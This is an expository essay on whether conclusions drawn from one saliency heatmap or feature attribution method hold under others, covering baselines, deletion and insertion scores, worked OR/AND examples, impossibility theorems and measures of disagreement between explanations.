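# Do findings from one saliency heatmap method hold for others?

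## What a heatmap shows and when a finding holds across methods

A saliency heatmap assigns a score to each pixel, patch or feature of one input to a neural network, usually a photograph, and shows the scores as a coloured overlay. Each score represents how much that part of the input mattered to the network's output. Heatmaps are also called saliency maps or attribution maps. Researchers use them to find out what an image classifier relies on, for instance whether it recognises a dog by the dog or by the lawn behind it. Dozens of algorithms, called heatmap methods, can compute the scores, and they often produce different maps for the same network and photograph. A conclusion that rests on one method may therefore reflect a property of the method rather than of the network. Checking this requires testing the conclusion by other means, and what counts as passing depends on how the scores are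 computed and on the kind of conclusion.

### One classified image

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type built on local filters, on 1.3 million photographs in 1000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They then slid a grey square across a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball and recorded the probability the network assigned to "pomeranian" at each position. When the square covered the dog's face, that probability dropped significantly, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

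Colouring each position by the network's confidence produces a heatmap. It shows only that a grey square of this size, over this part of this photograph, lowers this network's confidence in this class. It does not show that the face alone would be enough for "pomeranian", that a blur would have the same effect as the grey square, or that the network recognises pomeranians in general by their faces, though it is easy to read these conclusions into it.

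In the same experiment, Zeiler and Fergus also mapped the internal feature that responded most strongly to a photograph of a car. That feature responded to the text on the car, while the network's confidence was most sensitive to the wheel. The two maps mark different places, but neither is wrong, because one shows where a part of the network responds and the other shows what the classification depends on.

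### Five methods and their formulas

Below, $x$ is the image, $x_i$ one of its pixels, and $S_c(x)$ the network's score for class $c$.

The simplest method is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored each pixel by the size of the derivative of the class score:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For colour images, they took the largest value over the colour channels. A high score means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. The pixel's score describes only tiny changes to the image, so removing the pixel can have a quite different effect.

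Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up gradients along a straight line from some neutral image $x'$, such as an all-black one, to the real image:

$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. Each pixel receives a share of the total change in $S_c$ between the neutral image and the real one. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

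Grad-CAM starts from inside the network. The last convolutional layer of a CNN holds a stack of small grids, the feature maps $A^k$, each of which responds to some pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells and add the grids together:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

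Grad-CAM uses the ReLU function to set negative values to zero, so its map shows only evidence in favour of the class. For the older CNNs in the Grad-CAM experiments, the map has 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the whole photograph. A grid this coarse can mark a head but can hardly pick out a detail as small as an eye.

Occlusion is the grey-square procedure. For a patch $P$,

$$M_P = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } P \text{ replaced})$$

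It is one of the perturbation methods, which need no access to the inside of the network. A later one, RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), dims random parts of the image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the network's average confidence over the trials in which that pixel stayed visible.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint cost or gain among players. Here the players are the features in the set $N$, and $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the features in $S$ are present:

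$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The formula gives the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be added in far too many orders to compute, so any practical version has to sample orders or work with large patches instead of single pixels.

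Another family of methods uses the attention weights of transformers, networks that use attention to relate image patches to one another. CNNs don't have these weights, so these methods have no CNN equivalent.

### The baseline

Three of these computations (Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values) compare the image with a version in which something is absent. A network can't process an image with missing pixels, so other content has to replace them, and that content is called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues explain the intuition that we blame an outcome on a cause by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM use no explicit baseline, so they measure only sensitivity at the image itself.

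*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zeros, the average of the data, random training examples and a blurred copy of the image as common baselines. The choice of baseline affects the map. In the formula for Integrated Gradients, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the pixel equals the baseline, so with a black baseline a pure black pixel scores zero whatever the network does with it. This would matter for a photograph in which a network mistook a black sheep for a cow, as Petsiuk and colleagues found.

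Shapley values show the same dependence in another form. The Shapley value is provably the only division of credit with certain desirable properties, but the proof takes $v$ as given. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares two ways of defining $v$: filling in absent features from a baseline, and averaging the output over data points that share the features still present. In a linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had no influence on the prediction. The baseline version gave them zero credit, while the averaging version gave them some.

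Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two maps is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. This seems right for comparing maps, but it applies less to findings. A finding such as "this network relies on the wheel" is a claim about the network, so it can be false whichever assumptions one prefers.

### Insertion and deletion scores

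Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores for heatmaps. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence against the fraction of pixels removed, with the most important pixels removed first. A low score is better because removing the pixels marked as important by a good heatmap makes confidence drop sharply early on. The insertion score uses the same pixel order but adds the pixels to a baseline image, so a high score is better.

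In an invented example, a photograph is divided into four patches: face, coat, paws and grass. One heatmap ranks them in that order. Another ranks the coat above the face but is otherwise the same. The network's confidence in "pomeranian" is as follows.

| Patches removed or revealed | Deletion, face first | Deletion, coat first | Insertion, face first | Insertion, coat first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
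| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area under the curve | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, and the end points count half, so the area under the deletion curve with the face removed first is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 + 0), or about 0.24. The face-first map scores better on deletion, while the coat-first map scores better on insertion. These results are compatible because losing the face hurts this network more than losing the coat, but the coat alone is better evidence than the face alone.

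Deletion and insertion tests also require a choice of baseline. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred copy for insertion because an oval region revealed on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier. For deletion they used a constant colour, because blurring a small region removes too little when the network can fill in the detail from the surroundings. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, reports that perturbation results also depend on the size of the pieces and on whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one.

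Researchers disagree about whether to trust the deletion or the insertion score more. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because the altered images stay close to the real one at first. It also notes that insertion rewards spread-out maps while deletion rewards sharp ones. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), by a group at Oregon State University, prefers insertion. In the group's experience, a mask can break the classifier by changing a few pixels, much as an adversarial attack does, and so get an excellent deletion score without covering what the network uses. Both concerns are reasonable, so a result that appears under only one of the scores deserves some suspicion.

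### Agreement is not faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the network's output depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* gives a strict version, in which the map should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no other. Agreement is how well two heatmaps match, which is much easier to measure. The two are easy to confuse. In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues defined faithfulness as the ability to explain the function the network has learned, but measured it by the rank correlation between their maps and occlusion maps. Across 2,510 images, the correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient. Occlusion is a sensible reference because it involves changing the image and measuring the effect on the output. But the result is still only a measure of agreement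 with occlusion, at one patch size and with one baseline, and 0.254 is a weak correlation.

Two methods can agree even when both are unfaithful. The Oregon State group relied on a method that scored well at locating objects, until other researchers showed that gradient-based maps of this sort tend to follow strong edges whether or not the classification depends on them. The maps looked right because objects usually have strong edges, and a second method that also followed edges would have seemed to confirm them.

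Two heatmaps can also differ when both are faithful. The Oregon State group describe a school bus that the network recognises from a small patch, although deleting this patch barely lowers its confidence because other parts of the bus are also enough. A map of what is sufficient for recognition would differ here from a map of what is necessary, and both could be faithful. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that maps can also differ because they answer different questions, such as "why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" Choosing the map that scores best on faithfulness does not resolve the disagreement, because different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

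### Three kinds of finding

Much of the confusion about whether heatmap results "replicate" comes from treating all findings alike.

Some findings concern where the evidence lies in one image, such as in the pomeranian's face. Such a finding holds under another method if that method's highest-scoring regions cover the same part. The comparison has to specify the size of the region and the amount of overlap required, and it can be no finer than the coarser of the two maps. Grad-CAM and a pixel-level gradient can both support a finding about the face, but Grad-CAM is too coarse to support one about the left eye.

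Other findings are statistics over many images. The pointing game, for example, measures how often the highest-scored point falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. For a single network on the PASCAL VOC photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues collected figures ranging from 65.80% to 90.60% across six heatmap methods, so a claim that this network "uses the object nine times in ten" would not hold. For a statistic to hold, a second method must give a figure close enough to support the same conclusion. If the finding is a difference between two groups, the second method must show a difference in the same direction that is still large enough to matter. The average may hold even when individual maps disagree, if their errors cancel out, but adding images will not correct an error that a method makes in the same way on every image.

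The last kind of finding is a ranking of networks, which holds if the order stays the same under another heatmap method, even when all the numbers change. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 people heatmaps from two CNNs, the more accurate VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on images that both had classified correctly, and asked which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. People rated VGG-16 more reliable by 1.00 with guided backpropagation and by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. The order held, but this was a weak test because Guided Grad-CAM is Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that the stability of explanations depends on both the network and the method. If so, a ranking of networks by stability is incomplete unless it names the method.

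A ranking of methods already compares the methods, so testing whether it holds means varying the score or the network. On ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues found RISE best, followed by LIME (another perturbation method), Grad-CAM and occlusion. The order was the same for insertion and deletion and for both networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. This is decent evidence that the ranking holds, but both networks are CNNs, and Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that rankings from CNNs do not reliably carry over to transformers.

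### Three kinds of check

The easiest way to check a finding is to test whether a second heatmap method gives the same result. This check is more informative when the two methods have less in common, both in their baselines and in how they use gradients.

In an intervention, researchers change something and check whether the network behaves as the heatmap suggests it should. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This supports the diagnosis of gender bias but doesn't show whether the maps had the exact regions right.

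A search does not use importance scores. It shows the network many combinations of patches from an image, with the rest hidden, and keeps those that preserve the prediction. The smallest of these are called minimal sufficient explanations. A search can therefore find several separate sets of evidence in one image, whereas a heatmap gives a single ordering. It still needs a baseline to replace the hidden patches.

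## Two small functions on which four methods differ

Nobody knows in full what a real image network computes, so nobody can check a heatmap of one against the right answer. Functions of two inputs are small enough to work out by hand. Two such functions are enough to make the plain gradient, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values disagree:

$$f_{\text{OR}}(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2), \qquad f_{\text{AND}}(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1)$$

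Each input stands for a piece of evidence in a photograph, with 0 for absent and 1 for present. The first function is 1 when at least one piece is present, like a network that recognises a school bus from its front or its back. The second is 1 only when both are present. A network with a single ReLU unit can compute either function exactly.

### OR and AND at the point (1,1)

The input to explain is (1,1), where both functions equal 1. The baseline is (0,0), where both equal 0.

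The gradient at (1,1) depends only on how the function behaves near that point. There $x_1+x_2$ is 2, well above the point where $f_{\text{OR}}$ levels off, so small changes to the inputs leave the output at 1 and both derivatives are 0. For $f_{\text{AND}}$, $x_1+x_2-1$ is positive, so the output rises one for one with each input and both derivatives are 1.

Occlusion sets one input to its baseline value and records the drop. For the first input,

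$$f_{\text{OR}}(1,1)-f_{\text{OR}}(0,1)=1-1=0, \qquad f_{\text{AND}}(1,1)-f_{\text{AND}}(0,1)=1-0=1$$

and the second input gives the same results by symmetry.

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line $(\alpha,\alpha)$ from the baseline to the input. The sum of the inputs along it is $2\alpha$. The slope of $f_{\text{OR}}$ is therefore 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, while for $f_{\text{AND}}$ it is 0 and then 1:

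$$M_1^{\text{OR}}=\int_0^{1/2}1\,d\alpha+\int_{1/2}^{1}0\,d\alpha=0.5, \qquad M_1^{\text{AND}}=\int_0^{1/2}0\,d\alpha+\int_{1/2}^{1}1\,d\alpha=0.5$$

For Shapley values there are two orders in which to add the inputs, and each counts half. With $f_{\text{OR}}$, the first input adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. With $f_{\text{AND}}$, it adds nothing if it comes first and 1 if it comes second:

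$$\phi_1^{\text{OR}}=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.5, \qquad \phi_1^{\text{AND}}=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0.5$$

The table adds two simpler functions for comparison. Each entry is the score of either input.

| Function | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ (OR) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ (AND) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
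| Always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four methods are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and occlusion measures the effect of losing one input. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the whole rise from the baseline between the inputs. That rise is 1 for both OR and AND, and the two inputs are interchangeable. Any method that shares out the full rise and treats interchangeable inputs alike must therefore give each input 0.5, whatever the function does in between. So the Integrated Gradients or Shapley scores alone don't show whether one input would have been enough on its own or both were needed.

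The gradient and occlusion also fail to distinguish some functions. Both give OR the same scores as a function that ignores its inputs, and they give AND the same scores as a plain sum.

The Shapley calculation evaluates the function with only one input present, which gives 1 for OR and 0 for AND. These values distinguish the two functions, but averaging then removes this difference.

### The same input from another baseline

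Now let the baseline be (1,0), so that the first input is already present and only the second changes along the line to (1,1). The scores are (0, 0) for OR and (0, 1) for AND. The first input scores 0 for both functions because its factor $x_1-x_1'$ is 0. The second input's scores differ because $f_{\text{OR}}$ stays at 1 along the line, while $f_{\text{AND}}$ rises with slope 1.

Integrated Gradients now distinguishes the two functions, although neither the functions nor the input has changed. The new scores are also easy to misread, because AND needs both inputs equally but the first scores 0. The scores now explain only the step from "first input present" to "both present". Sarpong and Commey make the same change of baseline for the product $x_1x_2$ and get (0.5, 0.5) and then (0, 1). AND gets the same scores, so Integrated Gradients doesn't distinguish the product from AND even when both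 baselines are used.

Something similar could happen with photographs. If a network still recognises the front of a bus in a blurred copy, a blurred baseline already contains that evidence, so the front will get little credit.

### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a general account of why such differences arise. They show that eight popular methods all do the same thing: replace the network $f$ by a simple function $g$ that imitates it on altered versions of the input. In their notation,

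$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

Here $x_0$ is the input, $\xi$ is a random alteration drawn from a distribution $\mathcal Z$ (the neighbourhood), $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the altered input, and $\mathcal G$ is the class of linear functions. The scores are the weights of the best $g$. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in what $g$ must match.

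| Method | How the input is altered | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise added | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | Whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, mostly staying near the original | Outputs |
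| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with weights from the Shapley formula | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Drop in output |

KernelSHAP is a common way of estimating Shapley values by regression. The entry for Integrated Gradients assumes a baseline of zeros.

This explains the 0.5 in the example. The constant that best fits a varying slope, in squared error, is the average slope. Along the diagonal, OR has slope 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, and AND has the same slopes in the opposite order. The average doesn't depend on the order, so it is 0.5 for both.

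KernelSHAP also gives OR and AND the same weights, but for a different reason. Sarpong and Commey note that its linear function must match the output exactly when all features are absent and when all are present. For both functions, this forces the two weights to sum to 1, and the best fit is 0.5 each. When only one input is present, the linear function predicts 0.5, which is too low for OR (1) and too high for AND (0). The sign of the error would identify the function, but a heatmap shows only the weights.

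Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f,\mathcal G)$ be the worst error, over all possible inputs, of the best simple function available:

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_{x}\ell(f,g,0,x)$$

However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$. One such neighbourhood is the straight line from $x_0$ to the input where the explanation's error is largest. The worst error on that line is the explanation's worst error over all inputs, which can't be smaller than the worst error of the best $g$.

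For OR, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the linear function through the origin with the smallest maximum error is $\tfrac23(x_1+x_2)$, which is off by a third at (1,0) and at (1,1). For AND it is $\tfrac13(x_1+x_2)$, which is also off by as much as a third. If the network is linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem is vacuous.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It rules out a single best method for all purposes, but it doesn't show that a method fails where it is needed, because the bad neighbourhood may be one that nobody asked about. The framework also excludes Grad-CAM, as well as gradient maps that discard the sign, since those maps can't recover a negative weight. Many published heatmaps of image networks are of these types.

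In the same paper, Han and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. They then altered the features that each method had ranked as unimportant, to see how little the prediction changed. When they replaced those features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The test favoured methods that used the same kind of alteration. This is also a reason for caution about deletion scores, because deletion replaces pixels with a fixed value.

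Occlusion agreed with Integrated Gradients in that experiment, but it agrees with the gradient in the OR and AND example. One likely reason is that Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give scores on the scale of slope times input. In the example both inputs equal 1, so multiplying by the input changes nothing.

This difference of scale has led to a disagreement about what a good method should return. For a linear model with weight 3 on a feature whose value is 2, the gradient gives 3, while occlusion and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give 6. Han and colleagues want a method to recover the model itself when the model is simple enough, so for continuous data they recommend methods that return 3 in this example. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, instead want a score to be a share of the prediction,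 so they consider a result proportional to weight times value ideal and plain gradients unsuitable.

Koenen and Wright trained a network on 2,000 simulated cases of

$$Y=X_1+X_2+X_3^2+X_4+\varepsilon$$

where $X_2$ averages 2 and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Consider a case in which $X_2$ is exactly 2. If the network has learned the formula perfectly, the gradient for $X_2$ is 1, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 2, and Integrated Gradients with the average case as baseline gives 0. The feature is moderately important, very important or irrelevant, depending on whether one asks about sensitivity, total contribution or difference from the average. Koenen and Wright argue that most of the disagreement among methods on real data comes from such differences in how methods measure an effect, and not from some explanations being better than others.

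### What complete and linear methods cannot establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a large group of methods and a common type of question, the differences between methods can't be resolved by picking the one that measures the right thing. The question is how the output behaves when feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value, for instance whether the output rises, falls or stays the same.

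The theorem has four conditions. First, the method must be complete, meaning its scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Second, it must be linear in a limited sense. When a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP (Shapley values applied to models) meet these two conditions. Third, the feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around its actual one, and the baseline must put some weight in that range but more than $\delta$ from the actual value. Fourth, the class of possible models must include functions that follow either of the two behaviours in question near the input and continue as two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this for piecewise linear behaviours.

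Suppose a user looks only at the scores and has to decide between the two behaviours. Let specificity be the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Then, for any decision rule,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A person who ignores the scores and tosses a coin already achieves equality.

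An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1, the baseline 0 and $\delta$ 0.2. Near 1, the first model equals $t$, so it is rising, and the second equals $2-t$, so it is falling. To the left of 0.8, each model follows a straight line down to 0.5 at $t=0$, the first from 0.8 and the second from 1.2. Both models equal 1 at the input and 0.5 at the baseline, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 0.5 in both. The score depends on the output at the baseline, and in a flexible model that output can change without affecting the behaviour near the input, so the same local behaviour can also receive any score.

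So a positive score doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't show that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which the researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival, an inference the scores alone don't support.

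Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy the requirements stated in the theorems, and the problem is what a user can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the result, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, does not match the theorems.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and scores may be more reliable on trained networks than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they show that even in a simple family of one-input models, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, any complete and linear score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time, for baselines that meet a mild condition. Second, they tested real networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted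 how the network's output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random on images.

The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it seems, because each feature in that test was a single pixel. Few people use a heatmap to predict the effect of slightly brightening one pixel; they use it to find regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, so in principle it applies to regions too, but the experiment doesn't measure how often heatmaps mislead about them.

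The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient can tell a sensitive model from an insensitive one without error, but this is guaranteed only for small enough changes to the input. Near (1,1), for example, OR is flat and AND is steep, and of the four methods only the gradient and occlusion give the two functions different scores.

Another way out is to query the network directly. If the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, then $n$ random trials detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with

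$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five trials give a sensitivity of 92% for one feature. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 trials for just over 90%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, so practical methods have to choose which alterations to try. Bilodeau and colleagues observe that several existing methods of this kind seem to work better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but that nobody has proved for which tasks they are reliable.

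A later paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), argues more broadly that an explanation of a single prediction supports no conclusion about the model's decision function unless we assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input. As a remedy, it likewise proposes giving more than one explanation for the same input.

### Whether disagreement says anything about the network

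Sarpong and Commey conclude from results like these that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function (the output assigned to each set of present features), a baseline, a path and a way of perturbing the input. Otherwise the disagreement reflects differences in those choices.

The principle is a sound warning against hasty conclusions, but taken literally it is false for the functions above. At (1,1), with the baseline at (0,0), the gradient equals Integrated Gradients for a linear function, is lower for OR, and is higher for AND. The two methods share neither a path nor a way of perturbing the input, yet comparing them distinguishes OR from AND, which Integrated Gradients alone couldn't do. The difference is informative because we know exactly what each method computes. Two methods that shared every setting would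 be nearly the same method, and a difference between them would mostly reflect numerical error.

With thousands of pixels, nobody can infer the shape of a function from two heatmaps in this way, because differences in scale, resolution and baseline are mixed together. In practice, a disagreement between heatmaps seldom shows why the methods differ, but it is a reason to query the network.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, examine the claim that a network's explanations are stable, meaning that they change little when the network is trained further. In their set of chest X-ray networks, the stability ranking depends on the heatmap method. They largely accept the objection that methods should be expected to disagree because they measure different things. But they argue that if each method measures something different,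 a result from one method can't support a general claim about the network. Researchers must therefore either test the claim with other methods or restrict it to the method they used, just as a claim of statistical significance has to name the test.

This reply seems right and is compatible with the more careful reading of Sarpong and Commey. The claim that the first input "matters" at (1,1) could mean three things. If it means that removing only that input would change the output, it is false for OR and true for AND. If it means that the input alone would be enough to produce the output, it is true for OR and false for AND. If it means that the input earns a share of the rise from the baseline, it is true for both. A researcher who has only the third result but reports that the input matters lets readers assume either of the others.

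The reply is less helpful on what agreement would show. Elangovan and Ting ask for at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values appear to qualify, since only the first uses gradients. But they agree perfectly on both OR and AND, so their agreement can't show which of the two functions is being explained. The problem extends beyond this example. Given the same baseline, every complete and linear method gives the feature the same score on the models that Bilodeau and colleagues construct. A second such method therefore adds no guarantee about local behaviour.

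A second method is useful when its result would differ if the finding were wrong. Occlusion would distinguish OR from AND, and so would evaluating the function once at (1,0).

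## Six explanation methods applied to the same predictions

The OR and AND functions show how methods can disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) studied how often methods disagree on models trained on real data, and how people choose between conflicting results. Most of the data were tables and text, so the "explanations" it compared were usually lists of scores, one for each feature, rather than heatmaps.

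### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three technology and finance companies in the United States. Of them, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often encountered conflicting explanations. The researchers recruited them through the companies' explainability groups and mailing lists, so the 84% applies to people who already worked with explanations. In a later survey, which included 12 of the same people, 14 of 19 respondents said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work.

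Twenty-one of the interviewees relied most on which features ranked highest, usually looking at the first five to ten. Nineteen looked at whether a feature counted for or against the prediction, and 18 looked at the order of the top features. Sixteen compared particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. All but one interviewee said the scores can't be compared directly, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP returns shares of a probability.

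### Measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Let $T_k(A)$ be the $k$ features with the largest scores in explanation $A$, ignoring signs. Feature agreement is the fraction of top features that two explanations share:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both explanations. Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The last two measures apply to any set of features that the user selects. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which for $n$ features without ties is

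$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

Here is an invented example with two explanations of one loan decision.

| Feature | Score from A | Score from B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| Debt | −0.40 | −0.45 | 2 | 1 |
| Savings | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3 | 5 |
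| Age | 0.10 | −0.25 | 4 | 3 |
| Years in job | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 | 4 |

With $k=3$, the explanations share income and debt, so feature agreement is 2/3, or 0.67. The squared rank differences are 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 8, so the rank correlation is $1-48/120=0.6$. Rank agreement is 0, because no feature has the same rank in both. A researcher could therefore report fairly good agreement or none, depending on the measure.

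Feature agreement also depends on $k$. In this example, it is 0, 1, 0.67, 0.75 and 1 as $k$ goes from 1 to 5. The last value would be 1 for any two explanations, because there are only five features. Even two random rankings of $n$ features have, on average, a feature agreement of $k/n$ and a rank agreement of $1/n$.

### Results for tables and text

Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients to predictions on four datasets. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, whom a commercial algorithm had rated as low or high risk for reoffending. German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. On each of these two datasets, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a set of gradient-boosted trees. The last two have no gradients, so only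 LIME and KernelSHAP could explain them. For the other two datasets, a recurrent neural network sorted sentences from news articles into four topics, and ResNet-18, a CNN, classified ImageNet photographs.

For the neural network on COMPAS, feature agreement among the top five features was higher than most other measures. This is weak evidence that the methods agree, because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. The measure therefore can't fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71. Krishna and colleagues treat values below 0.75 as notable disagreement.

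The rankings conflicted more clearly. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative on several defendants, so the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders for those defendants. This result doesn't show how often a user would encounter such a reversal.

On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Pairs with one method from each group consistently disagreed more. This pattern fits the difference between the groups, since the first two methods use slopes and the other two use slopes multiplied by the input.

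Rank agreement, which is an average over the top $k$ positions, fell as $k$ increased, so the methods matched less often at lower positions than at higher ones. Someone who reads only the top feature will therefore find fewer conflicts between the methods than someone who reads the top five in order.

Rank agreement was also lower for German Credit than for COMPAS, for both the logistic regression and the neural network. Krishna and colleagues suggest that explanations can differ in more ways when there are more features. Random rankings would match at 5% of positions with German Credit's 20 features and at 14% with COMPAS's seven, so part of the gap comes from the measure and isn't evidence that the methods work worse on German Credit.

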